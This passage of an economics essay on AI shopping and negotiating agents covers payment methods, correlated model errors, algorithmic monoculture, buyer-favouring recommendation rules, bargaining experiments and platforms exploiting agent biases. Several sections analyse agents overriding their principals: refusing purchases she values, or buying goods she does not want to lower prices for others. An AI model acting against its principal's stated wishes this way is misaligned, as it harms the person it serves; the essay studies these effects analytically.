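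Stablecoins are also cheaper for small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents for online card payments, which leaves the seller about a tenth of a cent from a 31-cent payment. The fixed fee matters much less for larger purchases, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* argues that cards suit agents that book flights or manage subscriptions for people. Visa would gain if this were true, but the claim is plausible because shops already take cards. There seems to be no published total for agents' card spending, so nobody can yet say which kind of money they use most.

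Even the x402 figures mostly count payments other than purchases by AI agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments on the blockchain Base, worth $44.1 million. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% as transfers within groups of linked wallets. Independent trade was worth between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached an identifiable service, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be fictitious. The range is wide because a blockchain does not record who controls a wallet.

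Hodge removed suspicious payments from his total and estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a larger figure. It counted every payment of the type that x402 uses and found that 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains.

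### When agents break with habit

Agents have moved away from popular products most readily where they can build a substitute themselves, as with caches and feature flags. They also adopt newcomers that work with what others already use. The package manager pnpm installs the same packages as the older npm, so a developer can adopt it before others switch, and Claude Code chose it more than twice as often as npm. In the game with Old and New, full compatibility would give New the extra 20 from the start, making it worth 34 to the first firm that adopted it, compared with 30 for Old.

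Compatibility can also let an established standard keep its position while the companies that supply it compete for each new customer. Fable usually chose PostgreSQL, a free and widely supported database, but in 40% of its answers about databases it didn't name a hosting company.

It is less clear what agents would do inside an established business. Moving years of records to a new database is risky, which should favour the old one, but a good coding agent could make switching less expensive by doing much of the work. The tests on new projects can't show which effect is larger.

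Agents that share a model could also change a standard by switching together, which individual people rarely manage. A person who switches early to a better system is at a disadvantage while almost no one else uses it. If agents running on one model chose for half of the firms in the game, and an update changed their choice to New, all of those firms would switch at once. New would then be worth 24 to each firm and Old 20, so agents running on other models would have a reason to follow. The change from Prisma to Drizzle suggests that a new model can change agents' choices this completely, at least for a tool that doesn't need wide acceptance.

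A similar switch between currencies would be much harder because sellers would have to change too. A buyer's agent can't pay in Bitcoin if the seller asks for USDC, and an American firm still owes its taxes in dollars.

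## When agents' errors cancel out and when they move prices

Agents that all make the same mistake can shift a whole market, but if their mistakes are scattered, prices may hardly move. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two ways mistaken purchases do harm. Even if prices don't change, an agent may buy its principal the wrong bundle of goods, which harms her as much as if she had made the mistake herself. Many agents' mistakes together may also stop prices from reflecting what people want, which can affect people who have never used an agent.

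According to Hadfield and Koh, prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move a price alone and if agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. But these conditions don't help a principal whose agent bought the wrong thing, even if someone else's agent made the opposite mistake.

### A market with two goods

Suppose a market contains equal amounts of two goods, A and B, and everyone owns an equal share of each good. A person who consumes a units of A and b units of B gets utility √(ab), so she does best by spending half her money on each, whatever the prices. If everyone does this, the two goods have the same price.

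Now suppose agents control 40% of spending, and all of them put 70% of it into A. The share of all spending that goes to A is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58

which leaves 0.42 for B. Since there is as much A as B, the price of A relative to B rises from 1 to 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, although nobody's tastes have changed.

If half of the agents put 70% into A and the other half put in 30%, their mistakes cancel and the relative price stays at 1. But each buyer gets 1.4 units of one good and 0.6 of the other instead of 1 unit of each. Her utility falls from 1 to √(1.4 × 0.6), or about 0.92, a loss of about 8%.

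The table compares these cases with a market in which nobody makes mistakes. The last row assumes that producers can switch from making B to making A at no cost.

| Agents' mistakes | Relative price of A | People with agents | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel out | 1 | −8.3% | 0 | −3.3% |
| All favour A, supply fixed | 1.38 | −7.2% | +1.3% | −2.1% |
| All favour A, producers adjust | 1 | −8.3% | 0 | −3.3% |

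When supply is fixed, the shared mistake does less harm on average than mistakes that cancel. As A becomes more expensive, the 70% that agents spend on A buys less of it, which leaves their principals with a better balance of goods. People who shop for themselves gain a little by selling some of their A at the inflated price. If agents controlled all spending, the relative price would reach 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, but everyone would still end up with the 1 unit of each good that they wanted, because the fixed supply is 1 unit of each per person.

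A wrong price does harm mainly by changing what producers make. At a price of 1.38, they have a reason to make more A and less B. Once they do, the price returns to 1, but the economy produces 16% more A than people want. If agents controlled all spending, everyone would lose 8.3%, compared with nothing when supply was fixed.

The wrong price also shifts wealth from owners of B to owners of A. Before production adjusts, people who own only A receive 16% more for it and people who own only B receive 16% less. A firm that makes B could fail even though its customers' opinion of B has never changed. If a later update makes the agents favour B, the new factories for A will have been a waste. The example leaves out economies of scale, which would make things worse for people who shop for themselves, because B would cost more to make in smaller amounts.

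### Why a large number of agents may not help

Suppose each agent's share for A typically misses the right figure by 20 percentage points, in either direction. Call this typical miss σ. If there are n agents of equal size and the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is ρ, the variance of their average mistake is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If agents' mistakes are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and the average of 10,000 agents typically misses by only 0.2 points. If the agents control 40% of spending, that error moves the relative price by about 0.3%. If ρ is 0.25, the average misses by about 10 points, and adding more agents barely reduces this. The relative price would then typically be about 17% too high or 15% too low. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross and So, 2026) describes the remaining error as a floor on risk that diversification cannot remove.

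Agents' mistakes can also have a nonzero average even if they are otherwise independent. For example, if agents favor products in the top row of a page, those products will sell too well, however much the agents differ in other ways.

Buyers can meet the requirement of being small and still move prices together if they use the same model. A person who buys one washing machine has no effect on its price, but an update to a model can change what millions of such people buy on the same day, as if they were a single large buyer. Just three products placed most of the agent orders on Forter's network, so it would be strange to assume that agents' choices are independent.

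### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. It looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since good models often agree simply by being right. Among the 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a concern because people will presumably want the accurate ones.

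Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two sources with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The paper does not conclude that the models are independent. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard, so it works worst when models really are alike. In the larger and more varied group, models still clustered by developer.

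This dispute matters less for prices than for judging whether agents are worse than people. If a misleading listing fools every agent, demand shifts by the same amount whether the agents were fooled because they are related or because the listing would fool anyone. But if it would fool anyone, people might fall for it too, and the agents may be no worse.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people and models give the same answer to questions with no right answer, such as naming any colour, city or car manufacturer. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, two different models 36%, and two copies of the same model 58%, averaged over 16 models. When the researchers rewarded participants for giving different answers, agreement fell to 4% among people but only to 27% between copies of a model. This is good evidence that models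 are more alike than people when nothing in the question favours one answer, though naming a colour is not much like buying a product, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The evidence on forecasting is less consistent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research on other questions usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging even a very large number of forecasters would leave about 88% of a single forecaster's typical error. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. How similar two models' errors are seems to depend heavily on the task.

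Training is one source of the similarity. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.70. In one open model family, preference training raised the correlation by 0.24 at one model size and 0.28 at another. Parikh traced changes in models' favourite brands to the same kind of training, so this training may also be making agents' purchases more alike.

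No one seems to have measured correlated errors in actual purchases. This would be hard to do, because researchers would need to know what each principal would have chosen if informed.

### What agreement between shopping agents means

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Moore and Moore (2026), in *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, tested four consumer agents, including Muse and OpenAI's Dots, in 11,307 runs. When one agent picked a product, at least one of the other three also picked it 73% of the time. All four agents had the same top pick in nearly a quarter of cases.

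The 73% figure makes any two agents sound more alike than they are, because each pick had three chances to find a match. Suppose each agent made one pick per request. All three of the others then matched it about 25% of the time, and one or two of them matched it another 48% of the time. The chance that any particular one matched is therefore at least

0.25 + 0.48 × 1/3 = 0.41

and at most 0.25 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.57. So two agents would have agreed in roughly half of cases or somewhat fewer. This is still a lot in a shop with hundreds of products, but it leaves considerable room for disagreement.

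The figure's source is also a reason for some caution. The article advises companies on how to win agents' business, and the firm ran the tests with The Prompting Company, whose customers include Nvidia and Google. Both firms have a reason to present agents' default picks as worth competing for. The tests also had no human comparison, and four people asked to find good headphones under $150 might choose some of the same ones.

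More importantly, we would expect good advisers to agree. Two agents that each find the best product 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree at least 81% of the time. If both improve to 99%, they will agree at least 98% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot tell from overlapping picks whether agents share an error or have found the same good product. They need a standard other than the agents' own choices. They can plant a right answer, as Allouah and colleagues did by making one of eight otherwise identical listings slightly cheaper, or ask buyers some months later whether they are happy with what they got.

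Agents may also agree because they read the same things. Moore and Moore report that Muse usually starts by searching Meta's own catalogue, which returns at most 50 options. When it also browses the web, it looks at an average of three product pages. They found that the agents chose mainly on price and reviews. If several agents rely on the same reviews, one batch of fake reviews could mislead all of them, even if they run on unrelated models.

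Whether such similarity is harmful depends on the accuracy of the reasoning and information that agents share. In Ross and So's simulated financial markets, more capable models behaved more alike. Having more agents in the market reduced risk when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became harmful when they shared misinformation. Most of the models that Chu and Hou tested were inclined to believe one such piece of misinformation, an invented clinical trial for a face cream.

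### When the best option runs out

Agreement can be harmful even if every agent is right, because some goods are scarce. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents each chose among 20 haulage companies every day for a month. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each market, all three models favoured the same company on the first day. In one market, it was the cheapest of the highly reliable companies, which is a sensible choice for one shipper but not for 50 at once.

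The favourite could not carry all those loads, and the simulation raised the price of any company that had to turn customers away. By the thirteenth day, the favourite's price had reached the maximum, and its share of first choices later fell from 74% to about 12%. The agents had spread out across companies, but the average price had risen from 0.53 to 0.96 and shippers' surplus had halved.

One good effect of the crowding was that agents that could not get their favourite company tried others with few or no reviews. One of these was 90% reliable but had a rating of 25% from four early reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 84%. Scarcity can therefore bring a newcomer business that it would not have won on agents' preferences alone. It would not help a new moisturiser brand in this way, because CeraVe can produce more to meet demand.

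Economists and computer scientists study problems like this as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in a random order, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the first firm gets the top-ranked candidate and the second gets the runner-up. Any mistake in the ranking then affects both firms, whereas a second, independent ranking would give another chance to spot a good candidate.

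Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, two firms can both end up worse off when they hire with the same algorithm. However accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that would leave both with worse employees on average if both adopted it than if neither did. Each firm still does better to adopt it, whatever the other does. The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect one would find the two best candidates.

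The losses may be fairly small. In a numerical example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Of the people they hire, 73% are highly productive if one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, compared with 69% if both read the same documents. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

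Accuracy can also matter more than variety. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs, firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though these models shared more errors than models picked at random. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

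These hiring results apply most directly to things only one buyer can have, such as a house, a hotel room or a worker's time. If a factory can keep producing a good, many agents choosing the same product does no harm in itself.

### Whether a mix of models would help

One obvious remedy, having people use agents from different AI developers, may not help. In the freight market, dividing the shippers among the three models had no clear effect, since the models agreed about which company was best. But Ezaki and colleagues did only five runs, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

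A mix of models can also be less varied in practice than it looks, because one model's agents may place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three small open models into a simulated stock market, where agents could buy, sell or do nothing. When a company announced layoffs in plain terms, the five Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders. When the announcement included more explanation, they placed 57.4%, although they were still a third of the agents. Across 30 simulated markets, the total went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell.

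Rewording another announcement, about issuing new shares, had an even larger effect on who traded, raising the share of orders from agents running on Qwen by 48 percentage points. But the balance of orders hardly moved, from 26 net sales to 29, because the other models' responses offset Qwen's. The same group of agents can therefore cancel out one shock and amplify another, and the number of models in use is not enough to predict which will happen. Because Li and Bandyopadhyay designed the market so that prices could barely move, they measured orders and not the effect on prices.

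In the freight simulation, better information had a larger effect than a mix of models. When agents could see how much capacity each company had left that day, concentration fell by about a third and shippers' surplus doubled. The agents were still just as alike, but they could now see when the popular company had too little capacity left to be a good choice.

### Concentration and individual tastes

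The two-good example assumed that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose instead that half of people want to spend 70% of their money on A and the other half want to spend 30%. If agents treat everyone as average and spend half of each person's money on each good, the relative price stays at its correct value of 1, but every principal gets the wrong bundle and loses about 8%. Correct prices therefore don't prove that agents are serving people well.

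Cowen was unsure whether agents would concentrate demand or learn how tastes differ, and the evidence suggests that this depends largely on what the agent knows about the user. Moore and Moore had agents choose between a Shark hair styler and a more expensive one from Dyson. With no details about the user, they chose the Shark 91% of the time. They chose the Dyson 51% of the time when the user had fine or colour-treated hair, and 88% of the time when she planned to use it every day. For graphic design software, the agents named Canva in 78% of runs and Adobe in none, but they always picked Adobe for a user who needed professional-level work.

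Something similar happened in the freight market, where each agent had a priority such as low cost or reliability. In the last week of one run, agents that put cost first paid an average price of 0.50 to companies that were 45% reliable, while those that put reliability first paid 1.48 to companies that were 88% reliable. Some of the remaining concentration arose because different kinds of shipper favoured different companies.

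Tests that give every agent the same short request therefore probably overstate how much agents would concentrate demand in real use. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the similarity earlier researchers had measured in models' writing came from giving the models the same prompt, although some similarity remained. Ballestero and colleagues found that models agreed less when each took on the characteristics of a different person. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, likewise expect user profiles to restore some of the variety that shared training removes. Many agents already keep such profiles, and Moore and Moore report that agents begin a search by checking what they have stored about the user.

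Even with good profiles, concentration could slow the discovery of better products. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject several common objections to monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, but accept that it tends to favour familiar options over unfamiliar ones. If everyone uses the same model and it underrates a new product, nobody buys the product, so no reviews appear to correct the mistake. If buyers used several different models, some buyers might try it.

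Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without jobs, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still get the second job. This argument applies less well to products, because one manufacturer can often supply the whole market. A stapler that every agent ranks second may never sell.

Agents are most likely to share errors about preferences that users don't mention and their profiles don't reveal. If few people mention noise when they ask for a vacuum cleaner, agents will tend to ignore it for nearly everyone, and these mistakes won't cancel out because they are all in the same direction.

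## How prices and the division of gains respond

Sellers set prices according to how buyers behave, so agents can change prices as well as which products sell. The price changes can help the people the agents buy for, even when the agents turn down purchases those people would have wanted.

### Refusing a price worth paying

Suppose one firm sells an app that costs nothing to copy, and potential buyers' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price p, a share 1 − p of them buy, so the firm earns p(1 − p) per potential buyer. Its profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where half of them buy and it earns 0.25. Those who buy at that price value the app at 0.75 on average, so they gain an average of 0.25, which makes buyers' surplus 0.125 per potential buyer.

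Now suppose every buyer has an agent that refuses to pay more than 0.25, however much she values the app, and the firm knows this. Its most profitable price is then 0.25. Three quarters of buyers buy the app, profit falls to 0.1875, and buyers' surplus rises to 0.75² / 2, or about 0.281. The total gain also rises, from 0.375 to about 0.469, because a quarter of buyers now buy an app that used to cost more than it was worth to them.

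The agent's rule works only if the firm believes it. If the firm charged 0.5 anyway, a buyer who values the app at 0.9 would miss a gain of 0.4 and would want to overrule her agent. So the buyer and her agent diverge once the firm has set its price, although she would have been glad to commit to the rule beforehand.

Enough buyers must also have agents that follow the rule. Suppose a share s of them do and the firm must charge everyone the same price. The firm can earn 0.25 × (1 − s) by charging 0.5 and selling only to buyers without these agents, or 0.1875 by charging 0.25, so it cuts the price only if more than a quarter of buyers have them. The price then falls to 0.25 for everyone, with or without an agent. If the share is smaller, the price stays at 0.5 and buyers with these agents buy nothing. Each buyer would prefer that other buyers' agents refuse the higher price while her own buys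 whenever the price is below her value.

A provider whose agent serves a large share of buyers could solve this problem by giving all of them the same rule. Relying on the same provider could therefore give buyers bargaining power, though it also makes correlated errors likely.

### Advice that is biased in the buyer's favour

If the app costs nothing to copy, agents could refuse any price above a penny and win buyers nearly the whole gain. But if each copy cost the firm two pence to supply, nobody would get the app under that rule. In *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, Ichihashi and Smolin (2025) study what an algorithm should do when the seller's cost is unknown.

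In Ichihashi and Smolin's model, a single seller knows its own cost and sets a price. The algorithm sees the price and the product's value to the buyer, and either recommends the product or doesn't mention it. They prove that the best rule for the buyer replaces her value with an adjusted one and recommends the product if the price is no higher than that. She does better under this rule than if the algorithm recommended the product whenever its value to her exceeded the price, because that would leave the seller free to charge the usual monopoly price.

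When costs and values are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, the adjusted value is (1 + v)/4, where v is the true value. A buyer who values the product at 0.9 gets a recommendation only at prices up to 0.475. A buyer who values it at 0.1 gets one at any price up to 0.275, including prices above what the product is worth to her. Sellers therefore lose many sales at high prices and gain extra sales at low ones. Every seller that stays in the market cuts its price by 0.25, so a seller with a cost of 0.2 goes from 0.6 to 0.35. Sellers with costs above 0.5 drop out.

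The buyer is better off following this advice even if she knows about the bias. For example, when the algorithm recommends a product priced at 0.35, the product is worth 0.7 to her on average.

The table gives the average gains that follow from their formulas in this example.

| Algorithm's rule | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend if value exceeds price | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
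| Best rule for the buyer | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Best rule for the seller | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The rule that is best for the buyer doubles her gain at the seller's expense. Under the rule that is best for the seller, the buyer receives so many poor recommendations that she gains nothing on average, although a greater number of worthwhile trades take place. A provider that earns commissions could use the same technology to move towards the seller's best rule.

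The result holds only if the algorithm follows a fixed rule that sellers know, and if the algorithm knows how costs are distributed. The basic model also assumes that the buyer can't find the product without the algorithm, though this matters less when costs are very uncertain. Most of the results still hold with several competing sellers. Current shopping agents don't fit the assumption of a fixed, known rule very well, since a model update can suddenly change which products they choose most often.

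If the assumptions do hold, sellers gain nothing on average from learning what each buyer would pay. The algorithm adapts its rule, and the average price, profit and buyers' surplus stay the same, though people who value a product highly pay more and those who value it less pay less. Alavi and Nozari found that agents reveal their principals' budgets through the way they shop. The adapted rule protects buyers, on average, from sellers who learn this information, but an agent that simply recommends anything worth its price could let a seller that knows its principal's budget take her entire gain.

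### Buying too readily

Agents can also lower a price by being easy to sell to when the price is low. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies this in a model of persuasive advertising, and Hadfield and Koh apply the result to agents whose choices depart from their principals' preferences. In the model, a designer can raise any particular buyer's willingness to pay, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase, and a monopolist then sets its price.

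In the earlier example of the firm with the costless app, a designer working for buyers would persuade people who value the app at between roughly 0.07 and 0.27 to pay 0.27, and leave everyone else alone. About 93% of people would then buy at 0.27, which earns the firm as much as selling to half of them at 0.5. The people persuaded lose up to 0.2 each, but other buyers save 0.23 or get an app they would otherwise have gone without. Buyers' surplus, before subtracting the cost of persuasion, roughly doubles to 0.25. A designer working for the firm would instead use the same power to raise demand at a price of about 0.82.

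Dai and Koh prove that the best plan always raises what a band of buyers will pay to exactly the final price, whatever weight the designer gives to buyers and to the firm. The proof assumes that the cost of persuading a group is the sum of the costs of persuading each member, and that these costs meet a technical condition. It also measures people's gains by their original values. If persuasion makes people enjoy the product more, as some economists think advertising can, then those who were persuaded may not lose.

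An agent is not being loyal to its principal if it buys things she doesn't want in order to lower the price for strangers. A provider could defend this practice only if each customer gained on average over many purchases, by sometimes being one of the people who value a product highly and benefit from its lower price.

Ordinary price sensitivity may achieve some of this without special design. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to price far more strongly when its prompt described a price-sensitive user. Under a standard formula, if a 1% price increase always reduces a firm's sales by ε%, the firm maximizes profit by charging ε/(ε − 1) times its cost. For an item that costs $10 to supply, the price would be about $27 with the agent's usual response (ε = 1.6) and $12 with the stronger one (ε = 5.6). Real responses vary with the price and rivals react, so these figures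 only illustrate how much an agent's instructions could matter. A person who isn't especially short of money might still benefit if her agent acted as though she were, provided enough other agents did the same and sellers didn't respond by making worse products.

### Choosing an agent's preferences for a negotiation

Many prices, especially between firms, come from negotiation. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that negotiators can gain by having someone with different incentives negotiate for them, which economists call strategic delegation. For example, a homeowner who badly needs to sell might send a relative who doesn't mind waiting.

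Fershtman and Judd applied the idea to competing firms in 1987. Suppose two firms make the same product for $10 a unit, and its price is $30 minus $1 for every unit they make in total. If both managers maximise profit, the price is $16.67 and each firm earns about $44. If one owner also rewards her manager for sales, and the rival knows this, her manager expands production and the rival cuts back. With the most profitable reward of this kind, her firm earns $50 and the rival $25. But if both owners choose the most profitable reward given the other's choice, the price falls to $14, which benefits customers, and each firm earns only $32.

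Hadfield and Koh point out that people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's. They describe a game in which people first choose what their agents want, and the agents then bargain. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows why patience is a good choice. Two sides take turns proposing how to split a gain, and each round of delay reduces what a side gets to a fraction δ of its value. If δ is 0.9 for both sides, the first proposer can keep a share x by offering the other side 0.9x, because that is what waiting a round to propose and keep x would be worth to it. So x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives the first proposer about 52.6% of the gain.

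Suppose the first mover instead sends an agent that acts as if its δ were 0.95. When the two sides differ, the first mover gets

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ the other side's. Its share rises to 0.1/0.145, or 69.0%. If the other side also sends a patient agent, the first mover's share falls to 51.3%. Each side does better with a patient agent whatever the other does, yet when both have one, the split is almost what it was. Nobody loses much, because both sides in this model know each other's patience and agree at once.

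Competition to send the tougher agent can be more damaging. Suppose each side can send a modest agent that accepts 30% or more of the gain, or a tough one that insists on 70%. Two modest agents split the gain equally, a tough one takes 70% from a modest one, and two tough ones reach no deal. If each principal expects the other to send a tough agent 40% of the time, both kinds do equally well, so principals may settle into that pattern. Then 16% of meetings end without a deal, and each side averages 42% of the gain instead of the 50% it would get if both sent modest agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that agent designers need a mediator because competition between them can leave everyone worse off in this way.

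### Tough and patient agents in experiments

By default, language models are less stubborn than the delegates recommended in bargaining theory. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they tended to make concessions and seek acceptance, though GPT-4o agents still did about as well as people overall.

Instructions can change how AI agents divide the gains from a trade. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 negotiations between six models from 2024, giving each agent a persona. The seller's product cost 40 units of an invented currency to make, the buyer would pay at most 60, and each side knew only its own figure.

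| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| None | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 |

Sellers with a competitive persona gained 8.4 units more than sellers with no persona, or 42% of the 20 units available. They did not seem to lose many deals. Only 4% of their rounds were draws, compared with 9% for sellers with no persona, and draws included failures to agree.

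Other experiments found that toughness backfired. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that disagreeable agents kept making counteroffers but rarely accepted one, so agreements collapsed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large online competition in which people designed negotiating agents. Warmth helped these agents do well. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many entrants had expected ruthless ones to win.

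Tough agents may profit by exploiting opponents that concede, which would reconcile these results. The older models in the persona experiment mostly conceded, whereas disagreeable agents facing each other have no such opponents to exploit. If this explanation is right, toughness will bring smaller gains as more people ask for it.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested patience more directly. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations over how much a buyer would order from a supplier and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew the level of demand. The patience levels stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design could explain. This supports Rubinstein's emphasis on patience, although the best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

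The prompts told both agents how patient each side was, so the experiment shows what happens when agents' patience is common knowledge. That is the hardest condition to achieve in practice, because a real supplier has no reason to believe a buyer's agent that says it can wait for months unless the supplier can verify the agent's instructions.

Bargainers in Rubinstein's model agree at once, but the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution to this game. Under the experiment's penalty for delay, the extra rounds reduced the joint gain by between 21% and 34% of the best possible total. This probably overstates the loss in practice, since software can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test.

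### Differences between people carry over

Deals might become more alike if everyone used similar agents. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for both a buyer's and a seller's agent, could practise as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how much their agents gained. Other participants negotiated in person under the same conditions.

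Everyone had the same goal and information, but the outcomes varied widely. Differences between the people who wrote the instructions explained 73% of the variation, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, also called *Agentic Interactions*. Measured traits, such as personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17%, and the text of the instructions explained about 63%. The researchers call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

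Agents also split the gains equally less often than people did. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that about 35% of deals between people were 50–50, compared with 14% between agents. The variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents. This is a fairly small difference, with a standard deviation about 8% higher, but it contradicts the idea that delegation makes deals more equal. Women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, while women's selling agents did better than men's. Delegation can therefore change who comes out ahead even if overall inequality hardly changes.

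Imas and colleagues found that a better model made little difference, but in Liang and Xu's experiment the choice of provider mattered a great deal. The buyer got 40% of the gain when both sides used OpenAI's models, 50% when both used Google's and 70% when both used Alibaba's. Liang and Xu gave every model the same prompt, while Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own negotiating playbooks. Detailed instructions may reduce the effect of a model's habits on the outcome.

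### Platforms and sellers that exploit agents

Predictable refusals can force a seller to cut its price, but other predictable habits can help it. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a platform with six sellers and one shopping agent. The agent was a formula rather than a language model, and it scored products on quality and price, then added points for a high position, an endorsement, persuasive wording or a nearby decoy that made the product look good. Affonso based these biases on earlier experiments, including the one by Allouah and colleagues.

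The platform set how much sellers' payments affected the ranking. Sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to optimise their descriptions. They learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. The table compares the results with those of a market in which the platform ranks products by quality and sellers don't optimise.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in buyers' surplus |
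|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Sellers' persuasive descriptions helped buyers when the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers had higher profit margins and could afford more persuasive descriptions. Once payments determined the ranking, lower-quality sellers could buy a high position and use persuasive wording to take advantage of it. The combined harm from paid ranking and persuasive descriptions was more than twice the 17.4% obtained by adding their separate effects. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because firms at different levels of the market jointly exploit buyers without any agreement, which leaves no evidence of the coordination that competition authorities usually look for.

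Sellers' efforts harmed buyers only when the platform ranked listings entirely by payment. When it gave payment two thirds of the weight and quality one third, those efforts still raised buyers' surplus by 7.6%. Even without its other biases, the agent's preference for high positions caused a 29.4% loss. An agent that shuffled the listings before comparing them might avoid much of that loss.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how Affonso built the simulation. The formula made persuasive wording more effective in prominent positions, which helps explain why the platform and sellers did more harm together. The agent never improved, and buyers couldn't move to another platform. Affonso also didn't simulate human shoppers, who favour the top of a page too and already use platforms that sell prominent positions. The 37.1% is therefore an estimate of the loss exploitation could cause compared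 with an ideal platform, not of what people would lose by switching to agents.

Sellers' pricing software can also raise prices when buyers' agents have no biases, since even an agent that checks every shop can't find a low price if no shop offers one. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

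### Who gains from having an agent

When only one side of a negotiation has a good agent, that side probably gains. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached just before the task. An ordinary customer would presumably do worse than these students. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Some of those suppliers may get worse terms, but others may gain from negotiations that Walmart would never have paid a person to conduct.

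When both sides have similar agents, much of the advantage cancels out, as it does when both sides are equally patient in Rubinstein's model. Both sides still save time and may make deals that would not otherwise have happened. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. But people who write poor instructions may lose to people who write good ones, and both sides can lose if they make their agents too tough.

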